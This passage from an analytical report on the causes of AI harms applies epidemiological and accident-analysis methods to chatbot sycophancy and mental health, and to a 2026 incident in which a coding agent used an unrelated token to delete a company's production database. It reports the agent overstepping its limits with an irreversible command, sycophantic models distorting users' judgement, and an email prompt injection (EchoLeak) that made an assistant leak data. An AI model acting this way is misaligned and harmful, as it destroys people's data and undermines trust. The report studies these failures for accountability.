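- Exposure: AI use itself affects health. Daily use of a companion chatbot might raise or lower a teenager's risk of depression.
- Confounder: AI influences both the suspected cause and the outcome, so that the two seem more closely linked than they are, or less. Researchers studying social media and depression could go wrong in this way if they ignored the algorithms that select what people see.
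- Mediator: AI lies on the path from a cause to its outcome. Higher income buys better AI tools, which may provide better health information and lead to better decisions.
- Effect modifier: AI changes how strongly another cause acts. False health information written by AI might do most damage to people who already find such information hard to judge.

They regard the last two as hypotheses that still need direct evidence. The distinction matters in Raine because, if ChatGPT made an existing vulnerability more dangerous, it was an effect modifier, and evidence of that earlier vulnerability is part of the explanation rather than a rebuttal.

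Chatbots are also an unusually unstable exposure. They adapt to each user, so two people who each use the same one for an hour a day may have very different experiences. They also change without notice. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on the forum Reddit, notes that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model because of an increase in flagged content. That month OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's voice mode to express emotions such as empathy more convincingly.

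### Small risks and many users

The amount of harm that an exposure causes depends on how many people have it as well as on how dangerous it is. The attributable fraction used for Claude's intrusions covers only exposed cases. In 1953, the American epidemiologist Morton Levin published a formula for the population attributable fraction (PAF), the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure:

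PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of people exposed, and RR is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. The numerator is the extra risk averaged over the whole population, and the denominator is the total risk, both as multiples of the risk without exposure.

The numbers in the following example are invented. In a population of 10 million, 20 percent regularly confide in a chatbot. One person in 1,000 who does not do so has a serious mental-health crisis each year, and the relative risk for those who do is 1.2. Then:

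PAF = (0.2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 1.04 ≈ 3.8%

Non-users have 8,000 crises and users have 2,400, for a total of 10,400. Without the chatbot the total would have been 10,000, so the chatbot accounts for 400. A much more dangerous product, with a relative risk of 10 but only 10,000 users, leads to 100 crises among them instead of 10, an excess of 90. The mildly risky product causes more than four times as many additional crises because 200 times as many people use it.

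The mild risk would also be much harder to prove in court. Of the 2,400 crises among users of the popular chatbot, 400 are excess, or one in six. Someone who knew only these statistics would have to conclude, for each crisis, that the chatbot probably did not cause it, so every plaintiff could lose. With the dangerous product, nine in ten crises are excess. A court that looks at one person's history at a time is therefore better at recognizing a large risk to a few people than a small risk to many.

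All this assumes that users and non-users are otherwise alike, but distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot in the first place. Distress would then be a confounder. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the chatbot has no effect at all. A tenth of the population is distressed, with a yearly risk of 5 in 1,000, and everyone else has a risk of 1 in 1,000. Forty percent of distressed people use the chatbot, against 20 percent of the others:

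| | Users | Crises among users | Non-users | Crises among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 400,000 | 2,000 | 600,000 | 3,000 |
| Not distressed | 1,800,000 | 1,800 | 7,200,000 | 7,200 |
| Total | 2,200,000 | 3,800 | 7,800,000 | 10,200 |

Comparing the totals gives a relative risk of about 1.32. Levin's formula then gives a PAF of about 6.6 percent, which would attribute about 920 crises a year to a harmless chatbot. Comparing users and non-users within each row gives the correct relative risk of 1.

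Putting such a corrected relative risk into Levin's formula is a common mistake, because the formula itself is valid only without confounding. A version that works with a corrected figure uses the share of cases that had the exposure, pc, in place of the share of the population:

PAF = pc(RR − 1) / RR

Selection can also hide harm. Parikh and colleagues report a survey of 1,163 US adults in which 20 to 21 percent of college-educated people used AI daily, compared with 8 percent of people without a college education. Since educated people tend to be healthier, frequent users could look healthy on average even if their use did them some harm. Chatbot use may also increase distress, which may then lead to more use. If so, simply comparing equally distressed people would remove some of the effect researchers want to measure, because their distress is partly a result of chatbot use.

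### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares are roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures estimate how many people seem to be in distress, not how many the chatbot harmed. Many were probably unwell before they used ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. Because such conversations are so rare, even a small rate of false alarms could also distort the figures considerably.

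Reports from users and their families describe the harm in more detail but give no rates. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 of them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users said they depended on ChatGPT's approval and compared this to addiction. They thought isolated people and people with mental health problems were most at risk. That would make isolation and mental health problems effect modifiers, but this was the users' opinion and was not measured. About 0.26 percent of users in the study worried that sycophancy gave people an inflated or distorted view of themselves.

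Randomized trials avoid selection bias in whatever the researchers assign at random. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialized less with other people. However, they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

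There is better causal evidence about sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that chatbots endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often than other people did. In the experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they preferred that model. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, sycophancy very likely caused the difference, but a shift in attitude after one conversation is very different from psychosis.

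No trial of this size could detect a rise in serious crises. At a hypothetical rate of 1 crisis per 1,000 people a year, a group of 1,000 would be expected to have about 0.08 crises in four weeks. At the same rate, researchers would need to follow about 430,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.2. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. They also found that no long-term cohort or nationally representative survey yet linked AI use to health.

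A change to a model can serve as a natural experiment, an event that alters people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so much that many complained, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in its trials liked it. The flattering replies were the mechanism, while the ratings-based reward and the decision to overrule the testers were enabling conditions.

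The update showed that a developer can change a chatbot's behavior for hundreds of millions of people almost overnight, but it is a poor natural experiment for measuring illness. It lasted only a few days, which is probably too short for much chronic harm to appear, and the earlier version of GPT-4o was already somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI made a larger change in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that many users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport. A study of that change would have to separate the effect of a less sycophantic model from the distress of losing a familiar one.

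### Bradford Hill's considerations

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, proposed nine considerations in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. He did not intend them as a checklist, and he thought none of them could prove or disprove causation by itself. The main ones apply to chatbots and serious mental illness roughly as follows:

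| Consideration | Evidence on chatbots | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is the relative risk large? | No reliable relative risk for psychosis or suicide | Unknown |
| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Similar stories from many users, but journalists and lawyers select which ones to publicize | Partly |
| Temporality: does the exposure come first? | Use preceded the crisis in the reported cases, but distress sometimes preceded use | Partly |
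| Gradient: does more exposure bring more harm? | Heavier users fared worse in Fang and colleagues' trial, but chose how much to use the chatbot | Not established |
| Plausibility: is there a credible mechanism? | Sycophantic replies make people more certain of their own views | Yes |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Yes for attitudes; no adequate test for illness | Only for attitudes |

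The evidence clearly meets only one of these, plausibility, which Hill warned depends on what people know at the time. The gradient may also be misleading, because Parikh and colleagues think moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful. The evidence makes it reasonable to believe that chatbots have seriously harmed some people, but it gives no basis for estimating how many, or even for saying whether chatbots raise or lower the overall rate of mental illness. Developers still have good reason to reduce sycophancy now, because the experiments show that it worsens people's judgement.

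### Finding an unexposed group

Most of what researchers know about AI use comes from chat logs and other company data, which cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. For example, researchers cannot tell whether OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent is high or low without knowing how often similar people who do not use ChatGPT plan suicide.

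One solution is a cohort that includes non-users from the start. Parikh and colleagues outline such a study of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression. Researchers would measure their mental health, social media use and friendships at the start, record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new episodes of depression. Starting with people who are not depressed reduces reverse causation, though some may already have milder symptoms that lead them to a chatbot. With repeated measurements, researchers could also use statistical methods designed for cases where chatbot use and distress affect each other over time.

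Researchers could also emulate a target trial. They would write a protocol for their ideal randomized trial, including who could enter, what each group would do and when follow-up would begin, then apply it to existing records. This method prevents some common errors, such as comparing people who have already used a chatbot for a year without harm with people who have just started. It does not adjust for confounders that nobody measured.

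When a developer changes a model, researchers can compare the change in outcomes among users with the change among non-users over the same period. If crises per 100,000 people rose from 10 to 13 among users and from 8 to 9 among non-users, the estimated effect would be:

(13 − 10) − (9 − 8) = 2 per 100,000

The calculation still works if users were worse off from the start, as long as both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. News about chatbots, or an exam season that affects students more than other people, could break that assumption. The estimate will also be wrong if non-users are affected by family members' chatbot use.

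These designs need both health records and usage data, and companies control the usage data. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require data-sharing, as they require safety reports on medicines already on sale. Some useful studies do not need an unexposed group. A developer can randomly assign users to different versions of a model and see which version is followed by fewer signs of distress. This would show whether a particular design does more harm than another, which is close to what the Raine family alleges, but not whether chatbots in general do harm. OpenAI ran this kind of comparison before it released the sycophantic update, but it relied on results about whether users liked the update.

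## A deleted production database: the methods compared on one record

The deletion of a company's production database in April 2026 took nine seconds, and both the company and its hosting provider published accounts within days. Investigators therefore have a clear sequence of events to reconstruct, which they lack when a chatbot contributes to mental illness. The case is small enough to analyse with the methods introduced so far and four others: fault trees, AcciMaps, a framework for incidents involving AI agents, and a formal definition of actual causation.

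### What happened

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms and similar businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), an AI coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It found mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

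To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an account. It found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the production database, the live one with customers' data. Railway's API, the interface programs use to give it instructions, carried out the command at once. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the result the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The backups were gone too, and the latest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect vehicles from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

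Railway later recovered all the data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote before the recovery, and he and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane says every Railway token had full power over the account, and that he had created this one only to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which to choose. Crane also says Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disasters. He acknowledges that deletions through the API were immediate, while anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to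 undo it. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and he calls its answer a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. The answer is weak evidence about what led to the deletion, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that produced the action. The rule the agent quoted also concerned git, a program for managing versions of code, but the agent had sent its command to Railway's API. Neither account includes a log of the agent's reasoning at the time.

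### The tests and models already introduced

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database. That decision is a but-for cause, and so are the token's wide powers and the immediate deletion. The lack of a confirmation step is a less certain cause. Crane wants confirmations "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", and his examples include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent could probably type the name as well, so approval through a separate channel would have been more likely to stop this one. Whether a condition counts as a cause also depends on which harm is being analysed. An undo window would not have stopped the agent from sending the command, but it would probably have spared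 the rental firms the disruption on Saturday, because Crane had contacted Railway within 10 minutes.

In Rothman's terms, the slices of the pie include an agent that deletes without asking, a powerful token within its reach, immediate deletion, and backups that the customer cannot use. A person's faulty script or a thief with the token could complete other pies, which would also include immediate deletion. Calculating an attributable fraction would require knowing how many agents had similar access and did no damage. That number is missing for later cases too. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a live environment for a test one, and calls this a lesson in the consequences of unrestricted rights. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool,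 deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Such cases could be evidence of a recurring condition (broad access) or a recurring mechanism (models that delete things too readily).

HFACS can cover the agent's act only if the analyst treats the agent as a frontline worker, which makes its guess about staging an error. The token in the file was a precondition, and the lack of anyone to approve the command was a failure of supervision. PocketOS's practices for storing tokens and testing backups belong at the organisational level. All of these findings suggest changes at PocketOS. Railway's API design mattered at least as much, but HFACS leaves it out, as it left out Arizona's regulators in the Tempe case.

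A CAST analysis can include both companies. Crane believed the token could only change domains. The agent, by its own later account, treated the volume as part of the staging environment. Railway had designed its API for scripts and programmers, assuming that anyone who sent a valid deletion command intended the deletion. Nothing corrected these beliefs in time. Crane saw no warning when he created the token, and the API did not report that the volume was live before deleting it. This analysis supports showing people what each token can do and having the API respond to a deletion command by describing what it will delete.

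### Fault trees

An engineer who builds a fault tree puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives. The engineer stops at basic events, which need no further breakdown. A simple tree for PocketOS, with customers losing access to their records as the top event, can be written as:

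loss = ((agent tries to delete and token allows it) or person deletes by mistake) and no undo and no usable backup

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, one that starts with the agent and one that starts with a person. The logic is the same as in Mackie's formula, but engineers also assign probabilities to the basic events.

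Nobody has published such probabilities for coding agents, so the following ones are invented. In a given year, there is a 5 percent chance that an agent wrongly tries to delete the live volume, and a 40 percent chance that it then finds a token that allows this. There is a 1 percent chance that a person deletes the volume by mistake. If there is never an undo or a usable backup, the yearly chance of a loss is about:

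0.05 × 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.03

A model that made half as many wrongful attempts would reduce this to 0.02. Narrow tokens that blocked every such attempt would reduce it to 0.01. An undo window that people missed one time in 20 would reduce it to 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015. The undo window reduces it most because it applies to both cut sets. Narrow tokens would reduce it more only if people's mistakes caused fewer than one in 20 of the deletions.

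The probabilities need care even when data exist. The 40 percent has to be the chance that an agent finds a token when it is looking for one. The chance that an agent comes across a token during ordinary work would underestimate the risk, because the PocketOS agent went searching. A tree also contains only the failures its builder has thought of. Before April, an engineer at PocketOS would probably have assumed that a token for domains could not delete a database, and so left out the branch the agent took.

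### AcciMaps

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, introduced the AcciMap in 1997. The analyst arranges contributing factors on levels that run from government at the top, through regulators, companies and managers, to the people, equipment and surroundings at the bottom. An arrow from one factor to another means only that the first influenced the second, so the map can include commercial pressure, which is hard to express as a gate in a fault tree.

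The two accounts support a map roughly like this:

- **Government and regulators:** neither account mentions a factor.
- **Industry:** companies connect agents to live systems faster than they make those connections safe, in Crane's view.
- **Companies:** Railway's API relied on old assumptions about its users, Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file.
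- **People and agents:** the agent found the token and sent the command, with nobody there to approve it.
- **Equipment:** one command deleted the live volume and put the backups out of PocketOS's reach.

Abdelwahab provides evidence for one of the arrows. He writes that Railway built its platform for engineers, but many customers now reach it through AI agents, which is stretching the API's original assumptions. The arrow from industry pressure to Railway's design has less support because it rests on Crane's opinion. Crane also criticizes Railway for promoting a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion, but this should not get an arrow because the agent called the older API directly instead.

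In a finished AcciMap, guesses look as solid as documented links unless the analyst marks them. The empty top level is also hard to interpret. Perhaps no law or regulator influenced the case, or perhaps neither company had reason to look for such influence. Still, of these methods, only an AcciMap would routinely prompt someone to check, and it could lead to a remedy beyond the companies involved, such as an industry standard for tokens.

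### Factors in the system, the context and the agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods such as HFACS to agents and sorts causes into three groups. System factors stay the same across uses and include the model's training, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as its instructions and the tools and information available. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly, though the term does not imply that an agent has a humanlike mind. These errors arise from the system and the context and are closest to the harm, so they roughly correspond to proximate mechanisms, and the other two groups to enabling conditions.

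The token is a clear contextual factor because it gave the agent more access than the task needed, which Ezell and colleagues list among the problems with tools. The rule about destructive commands is a possible system factor, since it named git but not hosting services and may have been too narrow. Cursor's documentation also described guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live environments, and an investigator would want to know why they did not stop this one. If the agent's explanation is accurate, the agent made an error of understanding when it assumed the volume belonged only to staging, and an error of decision when it did not ask Crane.

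None of the other methods breaks down the agent's behavior in this much detail, but this one requires private data: full logs of inputs and outputs, the model's reasoning, its exact version and settings, and the state of its tools. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could not tell from public information whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

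The PocketOS record also doesn't show whether the agent had any sign that the volume was live. If it had none, it made a factual mistake, and better labels might prevent the next one. If it had such signs and carried on, it would resemble Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged reckless, and better labels would do little. Only logs could help to distinguish these cases, and companies keep them for a limited time. Anthropic's default was 30 days when Ezell and colleagues wrote.

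The framework has no category for management or commercial pressure. An investigator using it would record that the token was too powerful, but the framework would not prompt them to find out why Railway had made powerful tokens the easiest choice.

### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation for cases in which the but-for test goes wrong. An analyst first writes a causal model, a set of variables with equations that determine the value of each from the others. In the version used by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

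1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. If the factor had been different, the outcome would not have occurred. The analyst may hold other variables at the values they actually had.
3. The factor has no superfluous parts.

If the analyst holds nothing fixed in step 2, this is the ordinary but-for test. Holding facts fixed helps when one cause prevents another from taking effect. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing fails the but-for test. But if the analyst removes the bombing and holds fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the refugees live, so the bombing is a cause.

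The dispute about PocketOS's backups creates a different problem for the but-for test. Suppose that Crane and Abdelwahab are each right about one obstacle. Let A be the agent's command, I the immediate deletion, S the storage of backups in the same volume, and C the flaw that made backups look unavailable. Then:

loss of access = A and I and (S or C)

S and C each fail the but-for test because if either one had been fixed, the other would still have led to the loss, as with two open paths out of a test network. Fixing both would have prevented the loss, and both fixes were needed, so S and C together are an actual cause and each is part of it.

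Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a degree of responsibility for such cases. If k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on a factor, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

The loss already depended on the agent's command, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The same is true of the immediate deletion. For the storage of the backups, C would have to change first, so k is 1 and the degree is 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. If Railway's account is right and the backups only looked unavailable, S drops out of the model and C has a degree of 1.

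The degrees here add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole. They also don't measure blame. If Railway had made a third mistake that was enough to keep PocketOS from its backups, the degree for each mistake would fall to 1/3, although Railway would have been more careless. An analyst who treated all such mistakes as one variable, "Railway's backup design", would give it a degree of 1. The result therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the facts.

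Beckers and colleagues also define harm. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default, and people can disagree about what the default should be. Crane's default was that a backup survives the deletion of the original, but Railway promised less than that in its documentation.

### What each method picked out

| Method | Causes in this case | Data needed | Where it stops | Fix suggested | Number |
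|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Agent's command, token's powers, immediate deletion | Sequence of events | Factors the analyst thinks to test | Any factor that passes | None |
| Sufficient causes | A set of conditions, with immediate deletion common to several sets | Sequence of events; counts of agents with similar access | Components the analyst lists | Undo window | Attributable fraction |
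| HFACS | Agent's error, stored token, no approval of commands | Interviews and company procedures | The organisation | Better supervision and token storage at PocketOS | Counts across many accidents |
| CAST | False beliefs about the token, the volume and the sender | What each controller knew | Edge of the control structure | Warnings and feedback | None |
| Fault tree | Two combinations of failures, both without an undo | Failure rates | Basic events | Undo window | Probability of loss |
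| AcciMap | Outdated assumptions at Railway, possibly industry pressure | Evidence from every level | Government | Industry standards | None |
| Ezell and colleagues' framework | Excess access, a narrow rule, a mistaken guess | Logs, reasoning, settings | The agent and its tools | Less access, broader rules, changes to the model | None |
| Actual causation | Agent's command and immediate deletion, then the backup flaws | An agreed causal model | Variables in the model | Factors with degree 1 first | Degree of responsibility |

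Most of the fixes concern enabling conditions, and so do the changes that Railway made. This lends some support to the claim that changing conditions would prevent more harm, but less than the table suggests, because both published accounts come from companies that could see the token, the API and the backups but not the model's training. The record contains almost nothing about that training, so an analyst has little basis for recommending changes to it.

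### How far analysts agree

All of the entries above depend on judgement, and another analyst might fill in the table differently. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured how much analysts' answers varied when they studied the Tempe crash. Thirty safety practitioners and researchers were trained in AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, applied each to the crash, and repeated the analyses four weeks later. The comparison used the second set of analyses from ten of the more experienced participants. Agreement was measured by a hit rate, the share of one analyst's answers that another analyst also gave, and anything above 80 percent was considered acceptable.

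The median hit rate was 42 percent for AcciMap and 57 percent for CAST. With AcciMap, analysts agreed moderately about which level a factor belonged to (57 percent) but much less about which factors had influenced which (27 percent). After four weeks, the average analyst repeated only 56 percent of their earlier AcciMap answers and 54 percent of their CAST answers.

These figures probably overstate agreement in real investigations, because the researchers supplied the factors and the analysts only had to place, classify or connect them. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues also used a ready-made list, asking 125 safety professionals to classify 95 causal factors. CAST may have had a further advantage in the Tempe test, because participants received a finished control structure and had 17 factors to place, compared with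 37 for AcciMap.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarizes a study of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, in which analysts had to find the factors themselves. The study compared four independent analyses of the sinking, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causes overlapped by 38 percent between the AcciMap analyses and by 65 percent between the STAMP analyses, but by as little as 8 percent between the two methods. Safety researchers describe this effect as "what you look for is what you find." Four analyses are a small sample, and some of the mismatch may come from using different terms for the same problem. Even so, the choice of method seems to have affected the result more than the choice of analyst did.

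Analysts agree more often when they use HFACS, perhaps because its categories are fixed. Those who applied it to air force accidents in Oman agreed on 65 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the category. Of the factors they recorded, 46.7 percent were unsafe acts and 9.8 percent were organisational influences. Investigators may therefore record fewer remote conditions than unsafe acts even when the method has a category for both. It is unclear from these figures whether the accidents had few organisational causes or the investigators had little evidence of them.

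Investigators also seem to agree less about remote conditions. In a healthcare study that the same reliability paper describes, three teams drew AcciMaps of one case. They were more consistent about factors at the level of people and processes than about organisational ones, and they drew 15, 21 and 31 links. Investigators therefore have a reason to concentrate on proximate mechanisms, which they can describe more reliably, but the lower agreement is not evidence that the remote conditions mattered less.

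### How lay people divide causation

Most people who judge an AI incident, including jurors and customers, use none of these methods. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people attribute causality in such incidents. In the first, 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which the system chose to do by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42.

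The ratings depended on who had chosen the harmful means. When the user explicitly told the AI to hack the accounts, the user scored 82 and the AI 62, although the AI still carried out the theft. Participants also judged people and AIs differently in the same role. When an AI explicitly told a person to hack accounts, the AI scored 56, compared with 82 for the human who gave that instruction.

A further experiment added the developer, which had failed to run adequate security tests. The developer scored 82, the AI 73 and the user 38. The user's score fell from 51 in the version without a developer, even though in the new story he also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The AI's score did not change significantly. Lay people can therefore give a remote condition a great deal of weight when they are told about it, particularly if it involves a broken norm. This counts against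 the idea that people always favor the nearest cause. It also gives whoever writes the account of an incident considerable influence over how others judge it.

The PocketOS case resembles the stories in which the AI chose the means, so these results suggest that people would mostly blame the agent. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many online commenters blamed Crane instead. The commenters were not a random sample, and many may have known the usual advice about tokens and backups, which would have led them to see Crane's lapses as violations of norms.

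Blame placed on an AI also has to be reassigned when money is at stake, because a model cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases. In one case, an AI deleted a business's data without checking with anyone. Of the 190 participants in this part of the analysis, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

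One participant first gave the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. When the AI was removed, they gave the victim 25 percent and the user 45, and the company's share fell to 30. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or victim instead of the company. Much of this was rescaling, in which everyone's share grows in proportion, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the user or victim gained more than rescaling would explain in 26 of 95 responses.

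An account that covers only the mechanism can therefore be expensive for people who had little control over it. In the PocketOS case, Crane was the user, and the rental firms were victims too. If a jury first blamed the agent and then had to reassign that blame, it could assign some to Crane and the rental firms, which would reduce what Cursor, Anthropic and Railway paid.

### Which method for which question

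The but-for test is enough to establish whether one factor was necessary, unless another factor would have had the same effect. Actual causation handles that case better, and a degree of responsibility helps show how many things would have had to change. Neither can rank remedies, because both concern a single incident. To rank them, a company that knows its own failure rates should use a fault tree, while a regulator with data on many companies can use sufficient causes and attributable fractions.

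CAST works well when several organisations each acted reasonably on a false belief, and an AcciMap is useful when an industry or a government may have to provide the remedy. HFACS is most useful for comparing many accidents within one kind of organisation, provided people did most of the work. Only Ezell and colleagues' framework is designed to explain why an agent acted as it did, and without logs its users will mostly be guessing.

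CAST fits the public record on PocketOS best, since both companies described what they had believed and where they had been wrong. The main gap is the agent's beliefs, which appear only in an explanation it wrote afterwards. If Cursor or Anthropic released the logs, an investigator could use Ezell and colleagues' categories to fill that gap. Ideally, two analysts would do this separately and compare their results before anyone drew conclusions about the model.

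## What AI incident databases record about causes

Few AI incidents receive an investigation like the NTSB's into the Tempe crash. For most, the main lasting record is an entry in a public database, usually compiled from news reports. Researchers count these entries to find out which harms are common and what causes them, so a missing field can distort their findings about thousands of incidents.

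### Four databases and their fields

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known databases. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news service, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The AIAAIC Repository also relies on public submissions and editors, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which describes the AI Incident Database as representative of the core data in both repositories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own.

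| Database | Size | Where an enabling condition could appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents (2026) | Description, editors' notes, optional labels |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | Summary, explanation of why the event counts as an incident |
| AIAAIC Repository | Hundreds of incidents (2025) | Core data similar to the AI Incident Database's |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Labels for main cause and type of risk |

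The OECD's total is larger partly because it includes duplicates. Articles about one event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching OECD entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

Free text can hold any condition that a journalist reported, but nobody can count conditions in free text without first reading or classifying every entry. The AI Incident Database's standard fields name the alleged developer, deployer, harmed parties and AI systems, and none of these can hold a condition. Some of its optional labels come closer. One set comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*,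 *GMF* and *MIT* pages give the number of incidents for the most common labels:

| Set of labels | Closest match to an enabling condition | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, early version | "Assurance", meaning that people could not adequately monitor or control the system | 16 of about 100 |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | "Unsafe Exposure or Access" | 47 |
| MIT | Two types of risk that include overreliance, competition between developers and governance failure | At most 40 of 988 |

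The last figure is an upper limit. MIT divides risks into seven types, and the five most common account for 948 of the 988 incidents. Each incident gets only one type, so a scam made possible by weak oversight counts as malicious use, and the weak oversight isn't counted. CSET's early field is similarly limited because it covers only causes "within AI system". CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents with a later version of its labels but stopped in June 2024.

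MIT's labels also list AI as the main cause of 699 of the 988 incidents (71 percent). This supports the claim that databases record conditions but give them little weight, since a label for a single main cause can't include a second factor. But it is weak evidence of what caused the incidents, because software applied the label to at least some of them, including the Tempe crash, where the NTSB attributed the probable cause to a person.

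### Inferring technical causes from news reports

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is the most detailed attempt to record causes in the AI Incident Database. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for news reports that explain little about how a system works. An annotator proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Identify the system's goal from the reports, such as translation or face recognition.
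2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and the methods those systems used.
3. Infer which methods this system probably used, with the help of expert knowledge.
4. Look up how similar systems failed, and infer the likely technical cause. One example is concept drift, in which the world changes after training and the system's predictions get worse.

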